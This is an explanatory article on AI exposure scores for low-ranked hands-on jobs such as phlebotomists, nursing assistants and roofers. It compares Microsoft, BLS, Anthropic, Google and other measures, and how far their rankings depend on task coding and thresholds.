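# Why phlebotomists, nursing assistants and roofers score low on AI exposure, and what that means for automation forecasts

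## What does it mean that phlebotomists, nursing assistants and roofers score lowest on AI exposure?

AI exposure measures how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do, or with what people already use it for. When researchers rank hundreds of occupations by exposure, interpreters, writers and customer service representatives are near the top. Jobs that consist mostly of touching or moving people and objects rank near the bottom, and phlebotomists (who draw blood), nursing assistants and roofers are common examples.

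Much of the attention to these jobs comes from a Microsoft Research study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It matched about 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to descriptions of the work in each US occupation, and listed the forty occupations with the lowest scores. None of the three jobs is the lowest on the list. The scores measure something much narrower than whether AI will affect a job, although many readers took the list to show which jobs AI won't affect.

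### The three jobs

Phlebotomists draw blood for tests, transfusions, research and donation. O*NET OnLine, the public website of a US government-sponsored database of occupations, also lists smaller tasks. These include confirming patients' identities, calibrating the machines that collect plasma, watching donors during and after the procedure, serving refreshments so that donors get some sugar, and using an interview, vital signs and medical history to judge whether a donor is suitable. About 140,000 people do this work, typically after earning a certificate, according to *Phlebotomists*, a profile from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

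Nursing assistants bathe patients, help them dress, eat and use the toilet, turn them in bed and move them into wheelchairs. They also measure blood pressure and temperature, and they listen to patients' concerns and report them to nurses. According to BLS's *Nursing Assistants and Orderlies*, they held 1,505,900 jobs in 2025, roughly a third of them in nursing homes and another third in hospitals, and they have one of the highest injury rates of any occupation. Orderlies wheel patients around the building, change linens, clean and stock supplies. They are a separate occupation, with 52,800 jobs and a different AI exposure score.

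Roofers cover buildings with shingles, slate, asphalt, aluminum or wood. The career site Roadtrip Nation reprints some of their tasks from O*NET: setting up scaffolding, clearing off snow and debris, and nailing or cementing flashing, the strips that make joints watertight. Two other tasks, inspecting a bad roof to choose a repair and estimating the materials and labor needed, take more thought than physical effort. BLS's *Roofers* lists about 166,700 roofing jobs in 2024. Roofers need no formal credential and learn on the job.

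The three occupations total about 1.8 million jobs, and nursing assistants hold more than four in five of them. Misclassifying nursing assistants would therefore change the number of jobs counted as least exposed more than misclassifying both phlebotomists and roofers would.

### Why researchers split jobs into tasks

O*NET breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, and Tomlinson and colleagues worked with 18,796 of those tasks. Each task is specific to one occupation. The phlebotomists' list, for example, includes serving refreshments to blood donors. Workers rate how important each task is to their job, and drawing blood from arteries gets 84 out of 100, while serving refreshments gets 68. Above the tasks, O*NET has broader work activities that several occupations share. It lists 332 at the intermediate level, such as "Prepare foods or beverages", and a small number of very general ones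 at the top, such as "Handling and Moving Objects". The leading general activity for phlebotomists is "Assisting and Caring for Others".

Researchers can rank occupations from chatbot data because occupations share activities. They identify the activities people bring to a chatbot and credit each one to every occupation whose workers do it, so phlebotomists get a score even though nobody observed them using Copilot.

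Economists study individual tasks because a new technology rarely does all the work of one occupation and none of the work of others. Asking whether AI can do roofing isn't useful, because the answer for estimating a roof's shingles and labor differs from the answer for nailing flashing. Once some of an occupation's tasks are automated, what happens to it depends a great deal on the tasks left over. Tomlinson and colleagues cite the economist James Bessen's account of bank tellers as an example. Cash machines automated deposits and withdrawals, a core part of the job, but the number of teller jobs rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more of their time on relationships with customers.

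This approach is limited because it treats a job as the sum of its tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues concede that the "connecting glue" between tasks also has value. For example, a nursing assistant might hear about a new pain while bathing a patient and tell the nurse. A task list separates bathing from reporting, but a machine that took over the bath would also remove the occasion for the conversation, an effect that no exposure score built from such a list captures.

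### Exposure, automation and augmentation

The US government now publishes its own exposure ratings. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, dated August 2026, sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure, using five outside measures that include the Microsoft scores. BLS distinguishes theoretical exposure, meaning that AI could assist with or complete some of the work, from exposure that researchers observe in records of actual AI use. The Microsoft score measures observed exposure, but the records of what people asked a chatbot to do don't show whether those people were roofers.

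BLS's exposure categories are relative, so "low" means only lower than other occupations. They are not forecasts of employment or wages, and they do not estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers it would replace. BLS also states that a low rating does not necessarily mean an occupation is safe from future technological change.

Exposure scores also combine automation, where a machine does a task in place of a worker, with augmentation, where a machine helps a worker do it. The Copilot data let us roughly separate the two, because Tomlinson and colleagues had a language model label both the user's goal and the chatbot's action in each conversation. For example, when someone asks for a recipe, the user's goal is to cook, while the chatbot's action is only to provide information. As a result, fast-food cooks rank at the 83rd percentile when the score is based on users'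 goals, but at the 6th when it is based on the chatbot's actions.

Tomlinson and colleagues call it a mistake to predict job losses where AI performs the work and higher pay where it assists, and the bank tellers are a fair illustration of why. Jobs can also be lost where AI only assists. If software lets four estimators price the roofs that used to take five, and nobody orders more roofs, one estimator is out of work.

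### The forty lowest scores

Microsoft Research's AI applicability score starts at 0 and combines how much of an occupation's work appears in the Copilot conversations with how successfully and how fully the chatbot handled that work. The paper first came out in July 2025, and a revised version followed in October 2026. In the revision, interpreters and translators score highest, at 0.492.

| Occupation | Score, July 2025 | Score, October 2026 | Place from the bottom, October 2026 |
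|---|---|---|---|
| Phlebotomists | 0.03 | 0.022 | 32nd |
| Nursing assistants | 0.03 | not among the forty | above 40th |
| Roofers | 0.01 | 0.009 | 16th |
| Orderlies | 0.00 | 0.000 | tied for lowest |

The list of the forty occupations with the lowest scores runs from the highest of those scores to the lowest, so it is easy to mistake the first occupation for the least exposed when it only just made the list. In July 2025 the first two rows were phlebotomists and nursing assistants, and dredge operators came last, with the lowest score.

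The order near the top of that first list meant very little. Nine of the forty occupations had a printed score of 0.03, so their order depended on digits the table left out. The revision gives three decimals, but the differences are still tiny. Phlebotomists and roofers are sixteen places apart, but their scores differ by only 0.013 points, less than 3 percent of the interpreters' score. It is reasonable to call both scores very low, but the gap is too small to read much into which is lower.

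Eight occupations in the revision have a score of 0.000: orderlies, floor sanders, pile driver operators, operators of rail-track equipment, foundry mold makers, water treatment plant operators, bridge and lock tenders, and dredge operators. Most of them run machines or plant. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that they measured only language models, and that other kinds of AI could well affect people who operate machinery, such as truck drivers. The zero for dredge operators reflects how few people ask a chatbot for help with dredging, and it doesn't measure whether a control system could steer the dredger.

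The list also includes highly skilled jobs. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons score 0.026, above phlebotomists, and prosthodontists, the dentists who fit crowns and dentures, score 0.015. Like dishwashers and roofers, these specialists work with their hands.

Nursing assistants very probably still score low, but since October 2026 they have not been among the forty lowest. They were second from the top of the 2025 list, and in the revised one they are replaced by helpers of extraction workers (in mining and drilling), the only change in membership. Their own score may hardly have changed while the scores of others, including phlebotomists, fell below it. The highest score in the revised forty is 0.028, so an occupation outside the list must score at least that much, and 0.028 rounds to the same 0.03 that nursing assistants had before. Their absence therefore doesn't show that their exposure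 to AI has risen. The revision also gives an average of 0.05 for healthcare support, the broad group that includes nursing assistants. That is the lowest average of the 22 groups, compared with 0.26 for office and administrative jobs.

### From a low score to "AI-proof"

The website Nurse.org ran the 2025 list under the headline *Nursing Assistants, Phlebotomists Top AI-Proof Jobs*. The two occupations topped the list because their exposure scores were the highest on it, and the article's own copy ended with dredge operators at 0.00. Calling the jobs "AI-proof" is the more serious mistake, because the finding was about one chatbot in 2024, not AI in general.

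Fore (2026), in *Microsoft researchers have revealed the 40 jobs most exposed to AI*, which Fortune first ran in July 2025, correctly began the low list with dredge operators. Fore repeated the researchers' warning about truck driving and quoted Kiran Tomlinson, the paper's lead author, as saying that AI cannot fully perform any single occupation. Yet Fore also described the lowest scorers as "unlikely to be touched by AI", which is more than a study of chatbots can support. The Australian Computer Society's *Are these jobs the most at risk from AI chatbots* noted that many people had read the study as a guide to which jobs AI would replace. Tomlinson had answered on X that the data could not show how AI's potential usefulness would work out in practice.

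The researchers then published a longer reply, Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*, which said that their study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated" and that the paper had explicitly cautioned against using it that way. They argued that a job is far more than its tasks, since an O*NET entry for writing reports leaves out the judgment, expertise and ethical considerations that go into a good report. They also listed limits of the data. The conversations ran from January to September 2024 and came from people who had chosen to use Copilot, and it was nearly impossible to tell work conversations from leisure ones. The researchers have since also changed the paper's subtitle from *Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI* to *Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations*.

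Most of that reply concerns the top of the ranking, where translators and writers had read that their jobs were finished. About the low end, Microsoft says only that a chatbot was unsurprisingly less directly useful for physical tasks, such as performing surgery or moving objects, and that the study did not evaluate any other form of AI. The caution applies equally to the low scores. The phlebotomists' score of 0.022 reflects how little of their job overlapped with people's Copilot conversations in 2024, which provide no evidence about machines that can find a vein.

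## What speaks for taking the low scores at face value?

A low exposure score can't show on its own that machines will leave a job alone, but it can support part of an argument for that conclusion. In steps, the argument is:

1. The AI in wide use today works through text, images and software.
2. Most tasks of phlebotomists, nursing assistants and roofers require touching or moving people or objects.
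3. Software alone therefore cannot do most of their work.
4. Robots that could do it are not in wide use, and will not be within five years.
5. So machines will take over only a limited part of these jobs in the near term.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it depends heavily on the forecast about robots, which is easy to leave out. Anyone can check how many robots hospitals and roofing firms use today, but the argument also needs a forecast of how many they will use in 2031. Without that forecast, it shows only that these jobs are safe for now.

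### Which premises the scores support

Exposure research best supports the claim about how today's AI works. In the Copilot data, Tomlinson and colleagues found that people mostly wanted to learn, communicate, explain or write something, and that the chatbot did best at communicating, explaining and writing.

The claim that these jobs are mostly physical comes from O*NET's task lists. Researchers use those lists to make the scores, so the scores can't confirm it. The lists do support the claim, though less fully for phlebotomists. O*NET OnLine rates monitoring donors as equal in importance to drawing blood from arteries, and judging whether a donor is suitable as only slightly less important. A machine that could only find a vein would not do some of the more important work.

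A low score also doesn't mean that a job is physical. Legal support workers average 0.06 on the Microsoft scale, the same as the group of healthcare support occupations that includes phlebotomists. Most legal support workers are paralegals, who spend their days on documents.

Software can't do physical work, almost by definition, and Tomlinson and colleagues assume this when they score what the chatbot itself does. They first discount the tasks that a classifier marks as physical, because a text-based AI can't perform them. So roofers' low score partly restates a sensible assumption. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) illustrates it with plumbing. Software can answer the customer, suggest causes for a leak, prepare a quote and book the visit, but it can't enter an unfamiliar building, reach a pipe in a confined space and repair it safely.

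The scores cover only software, so the premise about robots needs evidence about the machines themselves. Robotics researchers have only begun to link their tests to occupations. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) used the tasks and wages of each occupation to choose which physical simulations to include, and it reports no known earlier robotics simulation benchmark that drew on occupation data.

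### Ratings from before 2025

Other studies that measured exposure differently also put these jobs low, so the Microsoft result is less likely to come from some oddity of Copilot or its users. The earliest studies asked people to judge what AI could do. Those ratings are out of date as a description of AI's abilities, but newer measures still reuse them.

In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications were related to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. The applications included translation and image recognition but not controlling a robot, so occupations that depend on strength and steady hands were likely to score low. Roofers are at the 2nd percentile, according to Singulariki, a website that compiles published exposure scores.

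In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. Six human annotators and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The strictest version of the results counts a task only if the language model alone would save that much time. The most generous version also counts in full the tasks that would need extra software built around the model. Even on the most generous version, roofers score only about 0.1, or roughly a tenth of their tasks, and Singulariki puts them at the 11th percentile.

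Eloundou and colleagues also listed 34 occupations in which they found no exposed tasks. None of the three jobs is on that list, but roofers' helpers are, along with dishwashers, stonemasons and dredge operators. Singulariki's *AI exposure across work* averages the Eloundou and Felten ratings and places roofers' helpers at the very bottom. Helpers work on the same roofs as roofers, but roofers presumably score higher because they also do tasks such as estimating materials and choosing a repair, which a language model might speed up.

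On the site's headline figure for task overlap, roofers are at the 2nd percentile and phlebotomists at the 22nd. On the Microsoft scale, phlebotomists are among the lowest 5 percent of occupations. Both results for phlebotomists are low, but they would be on a list of the forty least exposed jobs only on the Microsoft scale.

Tomlinson and colleagues report an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 across all occupations between their scores and the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The square of that is 0.53, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. This is good agreement between predictions made in 2023 and conversations from 2024. However, the wide gap between office jobs and manual jobs could produce much of it, and the two measures could still rank the jobs near the bottom differently.

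### Newer measures

In 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor, published a refined index of exposure to generative AI. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues built it from worker surveys and AI predictions, and it covers the world rather than the United States. They estimated that a quarter of workers worldwide are in occupations with some exposure and 3.3 percent are in the most exposed category, Nordqvist reports. Singulariki lists roofers' task exposure on this index as 13 percent, close to the tenth of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues found.

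In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues judged that a language model could speed it up and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Uses that automate a task get full weight, and uses that help a worker do it get half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the task scores for each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent.

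Thirty percent of US workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers, have an observed exposure of zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's records. Their work is hands-on, as one would expect, but so many workers score zero that the score doesn't mark any one job as especially secure.

Slow adoption is a poor explanation for roofers' low score, because expert raters saw little in the job that a language model could speed up. In other occupations, slow adoption can keep use low. Claude covers 33 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although Eloundou and colleagues' ratings imply that language models could speed up 94 percent. In one of Anthropic's examples, from healthcare, a language model could in theory speed up authorizing drug refills, but the researchers had not observed Claude doing it.

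The most recent usage data come from *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which sorted almost 15 million interactions with Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. Manual tasks make up 28 percent of the tasks in O*NET but only about 5 percent of the work-related interactions. In 29 percent of occupations, no task reached the threshold of 25 users, and these occupations had larger shares of manual tasks than the rest. Home health and personal care aides, whose work resembles that of nursing assistants, are among the occupations with the least Gemini use relative to the number of people employed.

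When people did bring manual tasks to Gemini, they were overwhelmingly looking for information. This directly supports the premise that software alone can't do the work, because someone who asks how to test a car part still has to test it.

Occupations can also be missing for reasons other than physical work. Police patrol officers had no task above the threshold, and short-term substitute teachers were among the largest occupations that did not appear at all. Iscenko and colleagues note that some occupations may be too small to pass their privacy rules, and that workers in others may not use AI.

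The Google data are also useful because they are about two years newer than the Copilot conversations, and language models improved greatly in between. That progress evidently didn't change the overall pattern, since manual work is still scarce in chatbot use and chatbots are still used least for hands-on jobs. The two companies count differently, so we can't tell whether manual work has become slightly more or less common.

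### Where the measures agree and where they don't

The Budget Lab at Yale compared seven measures of AI exposure in February 2026. Nordqvist reports that the measures differed more about highly exposed occupations but strongly agreed that plumbers had minimal exposure, with construction and maintenance jobs also relatively low. Plumbers are a reasonable stand-in for roofers because both do skilled manual work at sites that vary from job to job.

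Agreement is much weaker between measures that look beyond language models. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) includes functions such as adaptive control, in which a system adjusts a machine as conditions change. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the labor market* (Webb, 2020) scores occupations from the text of AI patents. Across 762 occupations, the correlation between these two measures is below 0.2. The *Atlas* averages exposure over many countries, weighted by their economic output, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, the correlation of 0.73 is a poor guide to how well AI exposure measures agree in general, because Tomlinson's and Eloundou's teams both studied language models, which makes agreement easier.

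### The four BLS categories

The categories that BLS published on August 27, 2026, combine five exposure measures, four of which appear above. The fifth comes from *Generative AI and Firm Values*, for which Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply Eloundou and colleagues' framework to O*NET tasks.

| Measure | What it tracks | Who or what did the rating | O*NET data | Date of the AI |
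|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Links between ten AI applications and workers' abilities | Survey respondents | Abilities | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks a language model could do in half the time | Human experts and GPT-4 | Tasks | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks a language model could do in half the time | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tasks | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Work-related use of Claude | Claude | Tasks | 2025 |
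| Tomlinson and colleagues | Use of Copilot | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | Work activities | Mostly 2024 |

BLS first turned each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score strictly lower. For each occupation, it then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the average of the two ranks based on observed use. Finally, it used a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four groups based on these two numbers.

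BLS states no numerical cut-offs for its categories, such as a rule that the bottom quarter counts as low. An occupation's category depends on how it compares with the other occupations. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 of the 831 occupations, about a quarter, are in the very high category.

Under this method, roofers almost certainly belong in the low category. If two of their three theoretical ranks are about 2 and 11, the median can't be much above 11, whatever Eisfeldt and colleagues found. On the Microsoft measure, roofers rank sixteenth from the bottom, around the 2nd percentile.

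Phlebotomists probably belong in the low category too, though this is somewhat less certain because their theoretical rank seems to be higher. Nordqvist notes that BLS puts dental hygienists in the low category, and they, like phlebotomists, combine delicate work on a patient's body with asking questions and keeping records. The best guide for nursing assistants is the average Microsoft score of the group they share with home health aides. That score is 0.04, among the four lowest of all such groups, so nursing assistants probably belong in the low category as well.

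For BLS, a low category generally means that a job's requirements don't match current AI models well and that researchers haven't observed language models performing many of its tasks. BLS warns against reading a category as a forecast, and its projections show why. Web developers and customer service representatives are both in the very high category, but BLS expects employment to grow for web developers and fall for the representatives.

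The theoretical measures also describe AI from no later than mid-2023, and most of the five leave out image and video generation. The categories are also poorly suited to tracking change because they are relative. AI could become useful for many more tasks in every occupation, and roofers would still be in the low category as long as other jobs changed at least as much.

### How independent the measures are

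Another measure that puts these jobs low adds confirmation only if it could have come out differently. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, tested its findings on employment with five exposure measures and argued that their consistency gives those findings added weight. That argument is fair when the measures could have disagreed, but several of them could hardly have given hands-on jobs anything other than low scores.

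All five measures in the BLS categories use O*NET, and so does Google's. If O*NET leaves out part of what nursing assistants do, they all have the same gap. The ILO index is the main exception, since it uses an international classification of occupations.

Some of the measures are also based on others. Eisfeldt and colleagues reused the framework of Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings Anthropic uses to decide which tasks can count. If Eloundou and colleagues rated nailing down shingles as impossible for a language model to speed up, the task adds nothing to roofers' observed exposure, even if many roofers ask Claude about it. Three of the five BLS measures therefore depend on one team's way of judging tasks. BLS also estimated 211 missing ranks, partly from the same occupations' ranks on other measures, which makes the measures look slightly more alike than they are.

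Karpathy's *US Job Market Visualizer*, a website where a language model rates 342 occupations from 0 to 10, is an extreme case. The instructions to the model describe physical presence and manual skill as a natural barrier to AI, and give "roofer" as an example of a job that should score 0 or 1. The site's low score for roofers is therefore no evidence that their exposure is low, since Karpathy supplied the answer. He doesn't claim otherwise and says that the site is not "a serious economic publication". But charts like this one circulate alongside the research, and a reader who sees roofers at the bottom of both could count them as two findings.

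Even BLS's job projections are not fully independent evidence. Massenkoff and McCrory found that BLS projected slightly slower growth for occupations with more observed exposure, about 0.6 percentage points less over the decade for every 10 points of exposure, and took this as some independent validation. But BLS had used the Felten scores, and later the Eloundou scores, to choose which occupations to examine for effects of AI. This overlap may not explain the result, because Massenkoff and McCrory found no such pattern with the Eloundou ratings alone.

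The usage records are better evidence than the ratings because people could have used the models for tasks that experts had rated as infeasible, but they mostly didn't. In earlier data on Claude, about 97 percent of the tasks Anthropic observed were ones that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible for a language model. Copilot, Claude and Gemini all show little use for hands-on work, even though they have different users and their records come from different years. A peculiarity of one product is therefore not a plausible explanation.

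So there is a strong case for taking the low scores at face value as evidence about language software. It does little of the physical work in these jobs, and better chatbots alone probably won't change that within five years. The case doesn't extend to robots, because most of these researchers rated software or recorded its use. More measures of the same kind wouldn't show whether a robot can turn a patient in bed.

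## How far do the scores depend on the way tasks are coded?

Low scores can also come from how researchers measure exposure. They have to decide which work activity a conversation belongs to, how common an activity must be before it counts, which tasks are physical, and how much each task matters to the job. If other reasonable decisions moved roofers to the middle of the ranking, we would learn little about roofing from their low score.

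The Microsoft score is the easiest to test because Tomlinson and colleagues published their prompts, their checks against human raters and two versions of the results.

### How well the raters agree

GPT-4o matched the conversations to work activities. To check its matches, three of the researchers read 100 conversations. For each one, they marked which of 20 possible user goals and 20 possible AI actions fit.

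The three human raters averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 with one another, and GPT-4o averaged about 0.40 with them. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Raw agreement was well over 90 percent, but that figure is misleadingly high. Very few activities fit any given conversation, so a rater who rejected every candidate would also be right most of the time.

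Even the people who designed the study agreed only moderately on whether an activity fits a conversation, and they explain that one can often argue convincingly either way. Agreement was worse on scope, meaning how much of an activity the chatbot could handle. On a similar scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people averaged about 0.41, and GPT-4o averaged about 0.23 with them.

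The poor agreement on scope has a limited effect on how occupations rank. Tomlinson and colleagues also ranked occupations by coverage alone, the weighted share of an occupation's activities that are common enough to count. That ranking puts about 94 percent of pairs of occupations in the same order as the full score.

Coverage also explains why roofers score so low. Only 1.8 percent of their work, weighted by importance, falls under activities that are common in Copilot conversations. Each of those activities adds less to the score if Copilot often failed to complete it or could handle only part of it. Even if Copilot had completed all of those conversations perfectly and could do the whole of each activity, roofers would score at most 0.018 and phlebotomists at most 0.057. Either job would score much higher only if GPT-4o had missed many conversations about that job's activities. Scattered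 mistakes are unlikely to cause that many misses, but a consistent failure to recognize one important activity could.

Raters agree much more on which tasks are physical. GPT-5 labeled all 18,796 O*NET tasks by whether they require touching or moving people or objects, and two people labeled a random 200 of them. GPT-5's labels matched one person's on 183 tasks and the other's on 184 (kappas of 0.82 and 0.84). The two people's labels matched on 181 (kappa of 0.80).

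### What the coverage threshold does

Tomlinson and colleagues count a work activity only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of the activity in their conversations, or roughly 100 to 300 conversations in a sample of 100,000. At that threshold, 127 of the 332 work activities count as user goals and 87 as AI actions.

The choice of threshold greatly affects absolute claims, such as how many US workers have at least half of their work covered. If an activity has to make up 1 percent of the chats to count as covered, the answer is almost nobody. With the same conversations and a threshold of 0.01 percent, it is almost everybody.

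The researchers therefore avoid absolute claims and defend only the ranking of occupations. They recalculated the scores with thresholds spanning three orders of magnitude, and the ranking stayed much the same. They chose 0.05 percent because it left the fewest occupations with a coverage of exactly 0 or 1, since occupations tied at either value can't be ranked against each other.

That is good support for the claim that roofers are less exposed than editors. But the 1.8 percent coverage figure for roofing depends on the threshold, and a lower threshold would raise the figures for roofers and nearly every other occupation, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 1.8 percent of roofing.

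The defense is weaker for comparisons among the lowest scores. Water treatment operators score 0.000 because none of their activities passes the threshold. Yet when people did bring such activities to Copilot, it completed the task 92 percent of the time, and in 44 percent of cases it showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, compared with only 29 percent for phlebotomists. A lower threshold could well put water treatment operators above phlebotomists, and this change would barely affect a strong correlation across 785 occupations.

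### Fast-food cooks and paralegals

Some positions in the ranking seem to result from how tasks are coded. Fast-food cooks are at the 83rd percentile on user goals but the 6th on AI actions, largely because the activity "Prepare foods or beverages" appears 14.7 times as often among the things users want to do as among the things the chatbot does.

People asking for recipes probably account for much of this. Someone making dinner at home often has reason to look up a recipe, but a cook at a burger chain follows the chain's procedure and has little reason to. The researchers can't reliably separate work from leisure, so requests from home cooks add to the score of every occupation that prepares food. Cooks in private households reach the 97th percentile on user goals, and butchers reach the 83rd.

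This affects the low end of the ranking too. Because many people cook at home and almost nobody draws blood there, part of the gap in scores between cooks and phlebotomists may reflect what people do in their free time and have very little to do with how useful a chatbot is in either job.

Legal support workers are a stranger case, because they work at desks but their average of 0.06 is level with that of agricultural workers. About 367,000 of the group's 463,000 workers are paralegals, according to Singulariki's *Legal Support Workers*. If the group's average is weighted by employment, paralegals can't score much above 0.08, even if everyone else in the group scores zero.

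Other measures give paralegals very different scores. The human raters in Eloundou and colleagues' study gave them 45 percent. For *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi had seven newer language models rate every O*NET task. Paralegals scored 0.86 in those ratings, compared with 0.53 in GPT-4's 2023 ratings.

The low Microsoft score again comes from coverage. In the first version of the results, only 15 percent of legal support work fell under activities that were common in Copilot conversations, compared with 42 percent for lawyers and judges. Copilot was a free consumer chatbot, and Mouchel and colleagues point out that legal professionals rely on specialized services, whose use doesn't appear in a general chatbot's records. The low score therefore doesn't mean that paralegals are as sheltered from AI as farm workers.

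Differences in who uses a chatbot can distort scores more generally. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared the occupations behind chatbot conversations with the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4 percent of employment. Food preparation workers account for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of employment. They warn that an occupation can be nearly absent from such records because its workers have little access to AI or have been slow to adopt it, even if AI could do much of their work.

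Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely than Claude's do. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the data to match actual employment, the estimated link between exposure and employment shrank by 42 percent with the Copilot data and by 93 percent with the Claude data. Roofers also get a Microsoft score without using Copilot. But if an activity is performed only by roofers and a few other trades, and they rarely use chatbots, it will still seem to be something AI can't help with.

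A single low score could therefore mislead us about roofers, as it does about paralegals. But roofers score near the bottom on both the Copilot measure and measures built from expert ratings, while the expert ratings put paralegals near the middle or higher.

### Sorting a phlebotomist's tasks

The second version of the Microsoft results discounts physical tasks when it scores what the chatbot itself does. This discount is hard to apply to real jobs, because many tasks combine physical work with watching, asking or deciding.

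We could code six of the tasks that O*NET lists for phlebotomists by either of two reasonable rules. Under the first, a task is physical if any necessary step requires touching or moving something, which is close to the wording of Microsoft's prompt. Under the second, the label depends on whatever takes up most of the time. Mouchel and colleagues use a rule of this second kind when they rate exposure, so that a small part of a task can't decide its label.

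| Task | Physical if any step requires touch | Physical if touch takes most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing blood | Yes | Yes |
| Calibrating plasma machines | Yes | Yes |
| Serving refreshments | Yes | Yes |
| Watching donors during and after the procedure | Yes | No |
| Judging whether a donor is suitable | Yes | No |
| Confirming a patient's identity | No | No |

Watching donors involves steadying someone who feels faint, and judging suitability involves taking a pulse or blood pressure, but both tasks consist mostly of observing, asking questions and reading a medical history. If the six tasks count equally, the nonphysical part is one sixth under the first rule and one half under the second, so two careful people could disagree by a factor of three. These tasks are only part of the full list, so neither fraction estimates the nonphysical part of the whole job.

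The disagreement has little effect on the final score. Calling a task nonphysical raises the score only if the task also belongs to an activity common in Copilot conversations, and few of a phlebotomist's tasks do.

We can check this by comparing Microsoft's two versions. The July 2025 version did not discount physical tasks, so it in effect treated every task as nonphysical. The revision added that discount and seems to have changed little else. Thirteen occupations appear in both versions' lists of the largest gaps between user goals and AI actions. Their percentiles on user goals are the same in both versions, and only their percentiles on AI actions changed. Animal breeders, for example, fell from the 18th percentile to the 6th.

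Phlebotomists scored 0.03 without the discount and 0.022 with it. Even the most generous recoding would therefore give them about 0.03, still among the lowest scores. But the discount can change the order of occupations with similar scores. It evidently lowered phlebotomists' score more than nursing assistants', and the two changed places.

The task weights are also a matter of judgment. O*NET asks workers to rate each task's importance from 1 to 5, and Tomlinson and colleagues double a task's weight for every extra point because they believe the scale squeezes a very wide range of importance into five steps. Drawing blood from arteries then counts about 1.6 times as much as serving refreshments, compared with about 1.2 times if weights were proportional to the ratings. Neither figure includes a further adjustment for how many workers say they do the task. If O*NET has no ratings for an occupation,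 all its tasks get equal weight. The researchers had to drop 74 occupations that had no task data.

Treating a job as the sum of its tasks is a more basic problem, and better weights wouldn't fix it. BLS notes that all five of its sources ignore bottlenecks. If a phlebotomist spends most of a shift drawing blood, software that halves the time spent on labels and forms won't halve the time per patient. A task-based score can therefore exaggerate, as well as understate, how much AI would change a hands-on job.

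### When language models do the rating

Many newer exposure scores come from asking a language model what AI can do, and they vary greatly depending on which model is asked. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the same rules to the same tasks. Average exposure in the highest set of ratings was 3.6 times that in the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57 percent.

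Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the same research, gives the range as 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. One model put 3 percent of occupations at high risk, and another put 51 percent. Yin also reports that the models' rankings barely correlate. This is more damaging than a disagreement about averages, because people usually defend exposure scores by saying the order is reliable even if the numbers aren't.

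*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found that three more recent models agreed much more closely on the order. The paper scores occupations by whether AI could learn their tasks through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the correlations between the models' task scores were 0.87 to 0.90. The models also agreed on whether a task was physical in about 94 to 95 percent of cases, and all three gave construction the lowest average exposure.

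*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) likewise found only moderate agreement between models' scores, but the models tended to rank tasks similarly by how easy they were to automate. The largest disagreements were concentrated in administrative and clerical work. Older models gave scores about 0.1 lower on average than their successors.

These findings are easier to reconcile if models disagree mostly about desk work. Whether AI can halve the time an accountant spends on an audit depends on what software the rater assumes is built around it, how much checking the result needs and what counts as equal quality. A language model can't nail down shingles, however those questions are answered. Unstable ratings are therefore a much more serious problem for accountants' scores than for roofers'.

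Mouchel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, having produced four versions of their index. In some, the models saw news reports, research abstracts and workplace descriptions before rating a task, and in some the researchers adjusted the results to fit records of Claude use. Most physical tasks scored close to zero in every version. Of the tasks Microsoft classifies as physical, between 68.5 and 89.8 percent scored 0.10 or less, depending on the version, compared with 79.3 percent in GPT-4's 2023 ratings.

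The number of workers counted as exposed is far less stable. It depends largely on how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built yet. GPT-4's ratings put 5.5 million US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 if such tasks get no credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that evidence can't settle how much credit to give, because the answer depends on what the index is for.

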